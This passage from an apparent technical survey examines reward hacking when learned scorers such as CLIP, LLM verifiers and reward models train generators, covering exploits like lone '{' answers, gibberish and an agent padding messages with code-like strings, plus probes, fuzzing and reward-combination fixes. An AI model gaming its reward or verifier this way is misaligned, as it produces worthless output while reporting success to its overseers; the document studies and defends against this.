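The right-hand side is how much more probable the photograph becomes given the caption, and a list of keywords can identify a photograph as well as a sentence can. A captioning model estimates $\log p(y|x)$, which is the ideal contrastive score plus $\log p(y)$, leaving aside $c(x)$. The contrastive score lacks this second term, which a language model estimates and which is very low for garbled text.

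Experiments with CLIP fit this account. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* attributes the repeated words in its captions to CLIP's lack of a language-modelling objective. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) finds that CLIP matches a bag of words to an image well but ignores syntax.

### Where real scorers depart from the ideal

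The derivation requires the softmax loss, but in 2018 Luo and colleagues used a scorer trained with a hinge loss with a margin of 0.2. That loss is zero once a matching pair outscores a mismatched one by the margin. A lead of 0.5 therefore need not indicate a better match than a lead of 0.2, but the policy gradient still rewards it more.

Finite batches also move the learned score away from the ideal one. The ideal score does not depend on the batch size $N$, but how strongly training pushes the encoders towards it does. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the bound behind InfoNCE is loose when the images and captions share more information than $\log N$, which is likely for natural images. Even with 32,768 captions in a batch, $\log N$ is only 10.4. In practice, the right caption easily outscores wrong ones picked at random,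 and the loss is then close to zero. A random batch will hardly ever contain both the true caption "a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee" and the wrong caption "a red dog leaping for a brown frisbee", so the encoders have little reason to learn which colour belongs to which object.

CLIPScore also drops the temperature. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write the relation between CLIP's cosine and the probabilities as

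$$\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}=\frac{\exp\big(a\cos(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the image and $a$, the learned scale, is close to 100. A difference of 0.01 in the cosine therefore multiplies the ratio by $e$, or about 2.7. If the proxy scores in the frisbee example were CLIPScores, the gap of 0.15 between A and B would be a cosine gap of 0.06, which means a ratio about 400 times higher for B. Using the plain cosine preserves the ranking but makes large differences in match look tiny, which matters once another term, such as a KL penalty, enters the same sum.

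The ideal formula gives little guidance on text that almost never occurs in the training data, because both probabilities are close to zero. The score for such text depends on how the encoders extrapolate.

### Accuracy on ordinary outputs

The scorer that is most accurate on labelled pairs may still rank captions wrongly once a generator has been trained against it. In the frisbee example, the scorer correctly ranks 96% of pairs of different captions drawn from the generator before training, because nearly all of them consist of A and B. Once training has left only B and C, it ranks every such pair wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that good predictions on the outputs a scorer learned from do not guarantee good behaviour on the outputs of a generator optimised against it.

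The direction of an error also matters. A false negative wastes some of the learning signal by withholding reward from a good output, while a false positive rewards a bad output and makes it more likely. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the generator can learn to trigger the error. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although another model collapsed at 30%. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. An error that occurred only half the time did not spread, because triggering it earned too little extra reward.

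Static accuracy can help predict whether a scorer will work as a reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the generator worse, and judges at 92% or more improved it. But replacing a rule-based reward program with xVerify, a trained verifier that classified answers far more accurately, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Accuracy can also fall as the generator improves. The share of wrong answers that one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the answers came from stronger models, though that verifier had no reference answers to compare them with.

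### A verifier that became more accurate and easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on verifiers for mathematics. They collected 8,000 model responses to questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the reference answer. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

Three rule-based verifiers had a precision above 99%, so an answer that they accepted was almost certainly right. Their recall, the share of right answers that they accepted, averaged 86% for a simple string-matching program and about 93% for two programs that also interpret mathematical notation. A typical error was rejecting "45°" when the reference answer was π/4. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Recall was also lower for stronger generators, which solve harder questions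 whose answers are more complicated.

A language model can recover some of these rejected answers. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid scorer that applies the rules first, then uses a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to recheck the answers the rules reject. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with GRPO and no KL penalty. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid added about a quarter to the training time.

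The researchers then tried to improve the small verifier, which gave a second opinion on answers that the rules rejected, by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On those rejected answers, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Yet the generator trained with it reached a best score of only 55.6. The training reward surged at around iteration 450. The gold reward, which was based on GPT-4o's judgements, later fell steeply, and the run collapsed.

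The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with a long string of gibberish. On one question, the reference answer was 0.3 and the generator answered "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier treated the bracket as the set {0.3}, equated a one-element set with its element, and accepted the answer. It could fill in the missing 0.3 because the reference answer was part of its input.

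The static test missed this partly because it had far fewer samples than training. Each iteration produced eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, slightly more than the static test contained, and by iteration 450 the generator had sampled about 3.7 million responses. An output with a probability of one in 100,000 would be unlikely to appear in the test but would appear dozens of times in training, and each reward would make it more common.

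The same verifier also failed on other data. On a second mathematics dataset, the generator scored 55.5 after training with the verifier, against 58.7 with the rules alone. On general science questions, training with the verifier left the generator at 35.9, slightly below its accuracy before training, while training with the rules raised it to 41.4.

### Generative and discriminative verifiers

After seeing these exploits, Huang and colleagues wrote a set of probes by pairing each of 471 questions with 13 kinds of wrong answers, including lone symbols, random characters, instructions to the verifier, and claims such as "The answer is correct". Some of the verifiers are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the two xVerify models are discriminative and output the verdict directly.

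| Verifier | Precision / recall on answers the rules rejected | Probes wrongly accepted | Result as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B, untuned | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | No hacking seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | Hacking from about iteration 450 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | No hacking reported |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.1% | Not tried |
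| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | No hacking seen |

The fine-tuned model accepts nearly 200 times as many of the probes as the smaller xVerify. Static accuracy would not have shown this difference, because the two have the same recall and similar precision. Larger models are only partly more resistant: a 72-billion-parameter general model accepted 1.2% of probes, but a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12.0%.

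In a full training run with the larger xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate, and that training a model only to separate right from wrong may teach it to ignore surface features. They therefore recommend discriminative verifiers. Both explanations are plausible, but the only discriminative verifiers in the comparison are two sizes of xVerify, which has its own training data, so the data may explain the difference as much as the design does.

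Captioning models exploit CLIP even though it writes no reasoning. A matching model that writes no reasoning therefore also needs to have learned that broken text is a bad match.

A scorer can fail a probe without being exploited in training. The untuned reasoning model accepted 23.6% of the lone symbols, yet the generator never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to find it. If so, a scorer that was safe with one generator may fail with a stronger one, so the probes are worth repeating whenever the generator changes.

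### Scoring outputs that ought to fail

These results suggest a quick test for any frozen scorer. It starts with collecting a few hundred inputs, each with one output that people consider good, and making several kinds of bad outputs.

| Probe | Example for the frisbee photograph | Flaw it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | "beach a for frisbee brown a leaping on red a dog" | Word order hardly affects the score |
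| Repeated | "dog dog frisbee frisbee frisbee beach" | Each relevant word adds to the score |
| Empty | nothing at all, a full stop, or "{" | No content is needed |
| Generic | "a photo of an interesting scene" | One text scores well on any image |
| Off-topic | "a plate of pasta on a wooden table" | Fluency alone earns reward |
| Padded | the precise caption plus "cat, boat, umbrella" | False additions cost nothing |

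Translation has an equivalent of the generic probe, since certain fixed sentences score well on the metric BLEURT whatever the reference. For an image generator, the equivalent probes are blank, noisy, duplicated and over-saturated pictures. A scorer that reads instructions also needs probes that contain instructions.

For a 0-or-1 verifier, the result is the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts. For a continuous score, it is the share of inputs on which the probe scores at least as high as the good output. Results should be reported separately for each kind of probe, because an average can hide a severe failure on one of them. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a good response and one written to exploit the scorer. On average, they scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But when the bad response had its expressions of uncertainty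 removed, one model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs, far worse than chance.

A low false-positive rate can be misleading. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran 80 faulty tool calls through an existing validator for JSON, a structured data format. The validator accepted none, but it had also failed to parse any of them, so the test didn't show whether it could recognise a well-formed but wrong call. Testing good outputs in the same format as the probes helps catch this problem. Sample size also matters, because the true false-positive rate could still be around 1% even if none of 300 probes succeeds.

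### Can such a test predict what training will do?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) presents a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features of the situation, and the generator must explain the decision by citing the features responsible. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, another program can list every minimal set of features that suffices for each decision. The true reward is high when the explanation cites the relevant features and leaves out the others.

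Before training, they scored probe texts for 60 situations. The probes included faithful explanations, padded ones, and ones that cited only irrelevant features. They then computed each scorer's selection error and signed gap. The selection error is the chance that the worse of two probes with different true rewards gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. The signed gap is the average score minus the average true reward, and a scorer with a positive gap is optimistic.

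With the three frisbee captions as probes, the scorer gets the pair A and B right and the other two pairs wrong, so its selection error is 67%. Weighting the pairs by how often the untrained generator produces them reduces the error to 4%. The signed gap is +0.25, almost entirely because of the garbled caption.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each scorer. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact reward.

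| Scorer | Selection error | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards features that suffice for the decision, ignores extras | 0.208 | Score reached 0.940 while true reward fell to 0.667 |
| Rewards relevant features cited, ignores extras | 0.132 | Score reached 0.974 while true reward fell to 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 137 of 150 steps gave no signal; true reward fell to 0.714 |
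| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.030 | True reward rose to between 0.806 and 0.844 |

The first two scorers rate padded explanations too highly, and the generator learned to pad. One late explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The word count stayed normal, so a length check would have missed the padding. The third scorer has the largest selection error, but the generator did not exploit it in the same way. Every output already stated the right decision and earned full reward, so the advantages fell to zero. Random mistakes in reading the citations weakened learning but did not lead to padding, even at a selection error of 0.308.

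So the selection error alone did not determine the outcome. The audit also needed the sign of the gap and a short pilot run to see how often the rewards in a group were all equal. In all ten replication runs, the scorer that ignored extras in a sufficient set did worse than the exact reward, significantly in seven, but the size of the damage did not replicate. The audit is therefore better for identifying a type of failure than for predicting its severity. It also requires knowing the true reward of each probe, which for captions would require human ratings.

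### Fuzzing and stricter checkers

Hand-written probes cover only a small part of what a generator can produce. Fuzzing, a standard way to find software bugs, generates many odd inputs automatically. Ray applied it to verifiers by mutating responses and running each one through a weak verifier and a stricter one. A response that the weak verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate exploit.

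Ray's weak verifiers had deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting the first correct number anywhere in a response. They accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. These rates show how much damage such bugs can do, not how common they are. When Ray kept the candidate exploits and mutated them for one more round, every resulting case was an exploit. A simple trial-and-error search found a mathematics exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 attempts, and within four in all 100. The search was easier than a real generator's would be because it chose from a fixed pool of templates.

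Fuzzing can also show which repairs are worth making. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics verifier's false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers had no effect, and a tight numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false positives.

In the same test, math-verify, a widely used program, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. A stricter program rejected all 60, but it could parse only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A stricter checker may just parse fewer formats, so people should read a sample of the disagreements before concluding that the more lenient one is wrong.

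*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) applied the same comparison to programming. It sampled solutions from the generator before training and flagged those that passed a standard set of tests but failed an extended set. Gupta and Joshi report that about 15% of the samples were flagged, although only about half of the flagged samples they inspected were wrong. Yet the share of reward going to flagged solutions stayed flat during training, and the generator improved.

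In this counter-example, a false-positive rate that sounds alarming did no visible harm, probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one task, so a trick that worked on one task didn't help on another. By contrast, a lone "{" can work on every question. When a test finds false positives, the next step is to check whether one pattern succeeds across many inputs.

For an image–caption scorer, the stricter checker could be a larger model that reads the image and caption together, plus a grammar check. This checker would be too slow to run on every training sample, but here it only has to judge a few thousand captions.

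### Searching for what the scorer rewards

The simplest search is to draw several hundred captions for one image from the generator, sort them by score and read from the top. In the frisbee example, 300 draws would include the garbled caption 95% of the time, and when it appeared it would be first in the list.

A high score does not show which features of an output earned it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests possible explanations by editing responses. Given two responses to the same prompt, a language model suggests a behaviour that may explain why one scored higher. One edit adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and another removes it from the higher-scoring one, each changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

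When GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model's scores, 36% passed both edits. A small model trained on the results of earlier edits reached 48%. Since most explanations failed in both cases, a plausible explanation of a score deserves little trust until someone has tested it with the edits. Making the edits doesn't require a special model. For example, to test whether a caption scorer rewards repetition, one can add a second "frisbee" to a hundred captions and count how many scores rise.

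### An exploit that testing did not anticipate

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier is more careful than most. It compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with actions that human annotators specified. It requires exact matches for fields like an email's identifier and uses a language model to judge free text.

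During reinforcement learning with this verifier as the reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the final message is the only action to check. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex strings that looked like code, and the language model accepted them even though they contained no meaningful answer. Adding a general check on message style stopped this, and no exploits appeared in the follow-up experiments.

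Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering correct sequences of actions in ways that should or should not change the verdict. They note that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what an agent would do, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. On these runs the verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, while a language model that judged everything at once had a precision of 0.53. The runs came from agents built on a variety of models, so the 0.99 is the verifier's precision on ordinary attempts at the tasks, not against an agent that has learned over thousands of attempts what the verifier accepts.

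## Combining the matching score with other rewards

A scorer that fails one of the probes can still be useful if a second reward covers the failure. The usual method is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=w_1\,s(x,y)+w_2\,r_2(x,y)+\dots$$

Here $s$ is the matching score, and the other terms measure things it misses, such as grammar. With some matching scores, these other terms are hardly needed. One paraphrase generator became more fluent when trained on its matching score alone, but a captioner trained only on CLIP's score produced captions that became nonsensical toward the end.

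### Paraphrasing with a matching score alone

Li and colleagues trained their matching model on question pairs from the website Quora, and it distinguished paraphrases from non-paraphrases with 87% accuracy. They then froze the model and used it to reward a generator already trained on human paraphrases.

They turned each output's rank in its batch of $D=80$ outputs into a reward:

$$\bar R=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\delta\,(0.5-\mathrm{rank}/D)\big)-0.5$$

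With their setting of $\delta=12$, the best output gets a reward of +0.497, the 20th +0.45, the 40th zero, and the worst −0.498. A garbled output with an abnormally high score gets barely more than the others in the top quarter, so it cannot dominate the update. However, each batch mixes different questions, so a mediocre paraphrase of an easy question can rank high. Li and colleagues report substantial gains from ranking with learned scorers, but none when the reward was ROUGE.

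Seven assessors rated paraphrases of 300 questions for relevance (closeness in meaning) and fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The harder of the two test sets had less training data, and none of its questions appeared in that data.

| Reward | Relevance / fluency, easier set | Relevance / fluency, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 / 4.55 | 2.34 / 2.96 |
| ROUGE | 3.56 / 4.61 | 2.58 / 3.14 |
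| Frozen matching model | 4.08 / 4.67 | 3.20 / 3.48 |
| Matching model updated during training | 4.07 / 4.69 | 2.80 / 3.53 |
| Human paraphrases, for comparison | 4.69 / 4.95 | 4.68 / 4.90 |

Fluency rose even though the reward had no separate term for it. One likely reason is that many of the non-paraphrases were hard to tell from paraphrases. "Are analogue clocks better than digital" and "is analogue better than digital" differ by a few words but ask different things, so the matching model had to learn to use small differences. Li and colleagues also kept human paraphrases in the training, with a fixed reward of 0.1, which probably kept the generator's output close to normal sentences.

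On the harder set, the updated matching model did clearly worse than the frozen one on relevance and about the same on fluency. On Twitter data, where the frozen model was trained on only 50,000 labelled pairs, the updated model was slightly ahead on every automatic measure (45.7 against 44.7 on BLEU). Freezing therefore looks like the better choice when labelled pairs are plentiful.

### Averaging four scores

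The closest match to a question is the question itself, and neither this reward nor the assessors' guidelines penalised copying. *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Garg, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) needed new wording because it rephrased stock replies for customer-support chats. Its reward was the plain average of four automatic scores: similarity to the original reply, fit with the conversation, difference in wording (one minus BLEU), and grammar, scored by a classifier trained on acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Two annotators also rated 200 samples from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities.

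| Quality | Automatic score, before and after | Human rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.732 → 0.671 | 3.55 → 3.74 |
| Fit with the conversation | 0.731 → 0.726 | 3.88 → 4.00 |
| Different wording | 0.560 → 0.742 | 3.37 → 3.83 |
| Fluency | 0.867 → 0.873 | 4.60 → 4.44 |

The average automatic score rose from 0.722 to 0.753, and the whole gain came from different wording. The annotators also preferred the new replies overall (4.00 against 3.85), so training helped. But they rated fluency lower, while the classifier's fluency score rose slightly. The drop in the annotators' ratings is small for 200 samples. Still, a fluency score is also a proxy, and training can raise it without improving the grammar.

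An average also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Before fine-tuning, the generator wrote fluent replies that had little to do with the conversation, yet their average score was 0.660, not far below the final 0.753.

### Captions that tell two photographs apart

Captioners trained on CIDEr tend to be vague. Luo and colleagues show two quite different photographs that both received the caption "a large airplane is flying in the sky". To get more specific captions, they combined CIDEr with the contrastive loss $L$ of a frozen retrieval model:

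$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{CIDEr}(y)-\lambda\,L(x,y)$$

They did not use the loss alone because, unlike CIDEr, it does little to penalise clumsy language.

Using the loss as the reward has an advantage over using the raw cosine, because the loss is zero once the match clears the margin of 0.2, and a stronger match adds no reward. A caption that only ties with its closest rivals has a loss of 0.4. This lowers the reward by 0.4 with $\lambda=1$, about a third of the average CIDEr score of 1.26, and by 4 with $\lambda=10$, more than three times that average.

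The captions were tested on 1,000 pairs of similar images. The retrieval model and, separately, five people had to pick the image each caption described.

| Captions | CIDEr × 100 | Scorer picked the right image | At least four of five people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward only | 126.0 | 68.19% | 55.95% |
| $\lambda=1$ | 127.7 | 72.63% | 61.67% |
| $\lambda=10$ | 114.3 | 79.75% | 64.63% |
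| Written by people | – | 74.30% | 82.38% |

With $\lambda=1$, every measure improved, even CIDEr. Luo and colleagues suggest that the extra term helped training escape poor solutions. With $\lambda=10$, the captions helped people a little more but became less fluent, as in "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset in the sun-".

At $\lambda=10$ the generator's captions beat human-written ones by 5 points on the scorer, but were 18 points behind when people used them to tell images apart. This may be partly because the generator learned to mention whatever the retrieval model picks up best, and partly because human captions contain details that the retrieval model cannot use, which would lower their score even without any exploitation. People's accuracy was still rising, so the captions were not over-optimised for telling images apart, but the scorer no longer showed how far they were from human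 level. A second retrieval model with the same architecture, held out of training, gave almost the same figures (79.14% for the generator's captions and 74.14% for human ones), so it would not have revealed the gap.

Luo and colleagues also compared the objects, attributes and relations in each caption with those in the references. When the reward changed from CIDEr alone to $\lambda=10$, the score for colours rose from 7.2 to 12.9 and for counts from 8.9 to 15.7, while the score for relations between objects fell from 6.2 to 5.4. Colours and numbers help to tell photographs apart even when the rest of the sentence is poor.

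### The CLIP score on its own

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* describes an attempt to remove reference captions from the reward. The researchers trained a captioner on human captions for 15 epochs, then trained it for 25 more epochs with one of several rewards. In the table, retrieval is the share of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the right image first. The last column uses longer, more detailed reference captions that the researchers collected for 1,000 images.

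| Reward | CIDEr | Retrieval | CIDEr, detailed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| CLIP score | 11.2 | 42.5 | 13.9 |
| CIDEr + CLIP score | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| CLIP score + grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 | 19.3 |

Training on the CLIP score alone nearly doubled retrieval, to well above the 29.5 of human-written captions, but CIDEr collapsed. The retrieval figure is weak evidence of quality because a CLIP model also did the ranking. Many captions began sensibly and then became incoherent. One described a zebra standing "near a brick wall area area with grey stance position stance". The ending "motion stance ear stance" appears in both a caption about elephants and one about a man cycling past a train, so it is unlikely to describe either picture.

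Adding CIDEr to the reward prevented the collapse but also removed most of the gain in retrieval, probably because CIDEr varies on a larger scale than CLIPScore and so decides most comparisons between captions. In the run that used CLIPScore alone, its average rose by only 0.10. If the two scores are simply added, that has the same effect on the reward as a rise of 10 CIDEr points in the table.

### Teaching the scorer about grammar

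The same researchers then gave CLIP a grammar head, a small two-layer network that takes CLIP's vector for a caption and returns the probability $g(y)$ that the caption is grammatical. To make ungrammatical examples, a program corrupted human captions in one of five ways:

- repeating a phrase of up to three words, up to three times
- removing a phrase
- inserting random words
- replacing words with random ones
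- shuffling the whole caption

They trained the head and CLIP's text encoder together on these examples, along with CLIP's original matching task, and left the image encoder as it was. The captioner's reward then became

$$R(x,y)=2\,s(x,y)+g(y)$$

where $s$ is the CLIPScore. Suppose a grammar head gives the three frisbee captions scores of 0.98 for A (vague), 0.97 for B (precise) and 0.05 for C (garbled). With the proxy scores from before, the rewards are 2.18, 2.47 and 1.85, so the precise caption comes first and the garbled one last.

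In the real experiment, CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and retrieval stayed far above its starting point. Ten annotators compared captions for 50 images. They preferred the new captions in 51.0% of comparisons with the CIDEr-trained model, and that model's captions in 30.8%. The new captions had a smaller lead over those from the model without reward training (49.0% to 41.8%), and the two were almost tied on relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%). The paper calls the preference strong, which fits the comparison with the CIDEr-trained model better. The annotators did not rate captions from the model trained on the CLIP score alone.

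### How much of the CIDEr fall is exploitation?

CIDEr falls when a caption is garbled, but also when it mentions a detail, such as a blue sign, that none of the references mention. The run with the grammar head makes it possible to roughly separate the two causes. Its captions were about as detailed as those from the run with the CLIP score alone. They included 21.8% of the words that annotators had used for the background, compared with 20.8% for CLIP alone and 11.6% before reward training. But they lost only 39 points of CIDEr, compared with 99 for CLIP alone. By this estimate, garbling accounts for about 60% of the fall with CLIP alone, and extra detail or unusual wording accounts for the rest.

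Results on the detailed references support the same conclusion. Captions from the model trained with the CLIP reward alone scored 13.9, slightly above the 13.5 from before reward training, even though many were garbled. Adding the grammar term raised the score to 19.3. The CLIP reward had therefore added real detail, but garbling kept much of it from counting toward the score.

The 60% could be too high, because the researchers trained the grammar head on the same kind of captions that CIDEr uses as references. This may have made the captioner's wording more like the references. It could also be too low, because some errors remained. One caption from the grammar run described "a person walking on a bike", a mistake that the grammar head isn't designed to penalise.

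### Learning from the captioner's own mistakes

Hand-made corruptions may not resemble the garbled text that a captioner learns to produce. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, collected real examples. They trained two captioners on CLIP-based rewards, one using the original CLIP and the other PAC-S, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions. Both captioners then described every training image, and the researchers fine-tuned a new copy of CLIP to score these descriptions below the human ones. They then froze this copy and used it as the only reward for a new captioner.

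Before reward training, CIDEr was 112.4 and the average caption had 1.5 repeated words. Training with the original CLIP score as the reward changed these to 1.1 and 11.2. Training with the new scorer also lowered CIDEr and increased repetition, but by much less, to 81.4 and 2.6. Some of the drop in CIDEr from 112.4 to 81.4 again probably reflects detail that the references lack.

The source of the bad captions mattered a great deal:

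| Bad captions used to fine-tune the scorer | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Hand-made corruptions | 41.2 |
| From the captioner trained on the original CLIP | 57.3 |
| From the captioner trained on PAC-S | 78.9 |
| From both captioners | 81.4 |
| From both, plus hand-made corruptions | 60.4 |

The hand-made corruptions did worst, and adding them to the real mistakes hurt results. Corruptions may still be useful in other setups. The grammar head, which learned from corruptions, reached a CIDEr of 71.0, close to the 72.0 that Moratelli and colleagues reached with a comparable image encoder. Corruptions may have worked better there because the grammar head scores grammar separately, whereas here a single cosine has to reflect both grammar and content. All these comparisons use automatic measures, so they don't show which captions people would prefer.

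### Using a language model to judge fluency

A language model can supply the term $\log p(y)$ that a contrastive score lacks. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) does this in ESPER, a system that uses a frozen text model, GPT-2, to describe images. Training changes only a small network that turns CLIP's image vector into input for GPT-2. The main reward is the CLIP cosine multiplied by 50, minus 10, so a cosine of 0.20 gives a reward of 0 and a cosine of 0.22 gives a reward of 1.

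Besides a KL penalty, Yu and colleagues added two terms to guard against reward hacking. The first penalises any token (a word or part of a word) whose probability under a text-only language model falls below a limit. The limit depends on the length of the text, and is about 1 in 1,100 for a text of 10 tokens and about 1 in 33 for a text of 20. Tokens above the limit incur no penalty, so the generator gains nothing from this term by making ordinary text even more predictable.

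The second term penalises repeated words and phrases of up to three tokens. It is necessary because language models often give repetitive text a high probability. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes likely under the model, so a likelihood reward alone could encourage repetition.

ESPER reached a CIDEr of 78.2 without training on any image–caption pairs, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 63.6. People rated its texts as more relevant and informative on average than those of a method that uses CLIP to steer GPT-2 word by word. That method was slightly more fluent for stories and instructions, perhaps because its texts were shorter. These results come from using all the reward terms together, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

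The CIDEr score of 78.2 also depended on first training GPT-2 on the text of captions, without their images. With an ordinary GPT-2, the score was only 29.1. A difference in style can therefore lower CIDEr by almost 50 points, which is another reason not to treat a low score as proof that the text is garbled.

### Rewarding explanations from language models

*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni et al., 2025) applies the same approach to longer texts. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam. A frozen encoder turned the model's explanation and a tutor's explanation into vectors, and the reward was based on the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

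All explanations in this field resemble each other, so even a poor one has a high cosine. Pappone and colleagues therefore adjusted this score by subtracting the cosine between the model's explanation and an average vector for the dataset, then multiplied the result by 4 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. The subtraction does more than shift the scale, because stock phrases that would suit any question raise both cosines and so gain little. The team also added three rewards of 0 or 1 to the adjusted score, for the right answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section.

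Three language models compared explanations in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 1554 |
| Cosine + ROUGE | 1542 |
| ROUGE | 1507 |
| Score from a language-model judge | 1481 |
| No additional training | 1467 |

Adding ROUGE made the result slightly worse. The 12-point gap means the model trained without ROUGE would win only about 52% of comparisons between the two. The lead over the untrained model is larger, with a win rate of about 62%. No people took part in the comparison, so it does not show whether the explanations would help a student.

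Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on people directly. Their participants used a few hints from a language model to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The researchers first collected 21,263 of these decisions and trained a simulator to predict them from the text and hints. It predicted 71.0% of new decisions correctly. No model could do much better, because people who saw the same text and hints often disagreed.

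With the simulator frozen, they trained the language model to write hints that lead to correct decisions. If $q$ is the predicted probability of a correct decision, the reward is

$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$$

minus a KL penalty and 0.001 for each token. The logarithm makes bad hints expensive. Lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.1 costs 1.61, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 gains only 0.59. The floor of −5 limits the damage from an extreme prediction. A hundred extra tokens cost 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they raise $q$ from 0.50 to at least 0.55.

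In a randomised experiment with 693 people, the new hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7%. Hints trained in the same way, but with a simulator trained on decisions that a language model had made up, led to 55.1%. The two reward formulas were identical, so the difference came from the simulators' training data. Changing the weights or penalties would not have fixed a simulator that had learned the wrong behaviour.

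It is less clear why the hints worked. Shu and colleagues wanted them to direct people's attention without giving a verdict, but the wording can suggest one. For the same text, a hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests that an AI wrote it, while one about "informal emotive language" suggests a person did. Since the reward depends only on the decision, a disguised verdict can score as highly as a useful observation. A language model playing a participant was right 76.4% of the time, so people could have improved simply by following its judgement.

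### Choosing weights and scales

The size of a weight means little by itself, because scores have different ranges. What matters is how much each term changes between a good output and a bad one. In the frisbee example, let $w$ be the weight on the matching score, with a weight of 1 on grammar. The precise caption beats the garbled one if

$$0.75w+0.97>0.90w+0.05$$

which holds when $w$ is below about 6.1. It beats the vague caption when $w$ is above about 0.07. Any weight between these limits ranks the three captions correctly, but a value well below 6.1 is safer because the generator may find garbled captions with even higher scores. The probes from the earlier tests can supply the numbers for a real scorer.

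Dividing each term by its standard deviation is a common alternative, but it can make the weight on a fluency term unstable. Almost all ordinary captions are grammatical, so their grammar scores hardly differ. In the frisbee example, the standard deviation of the grammar score is 0.092 if the garbled caption makes up 1% of the sample and 0.005 if it is absent. The weight on grammar would therefore be almost 20 times larger without that caption. It's better to set the scale once, using a sample that includes bad outputs.

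For CLIP with a likelihood term, theory suggests starting with the sum $100\cos(x,y)+\log p(y)$, where 100 is about CLIP's learned scale. This sum roughly estimates how likely people are to write the caption for the image, so it favours vague captions. In the earlier example with "a dog outdoors", the precise caption scores highest only if the weight on $\log p(y)$ is below 0.6. Another solution is a limit like ESPER's, which penalises very unlikely text without favouring the most common phrases.

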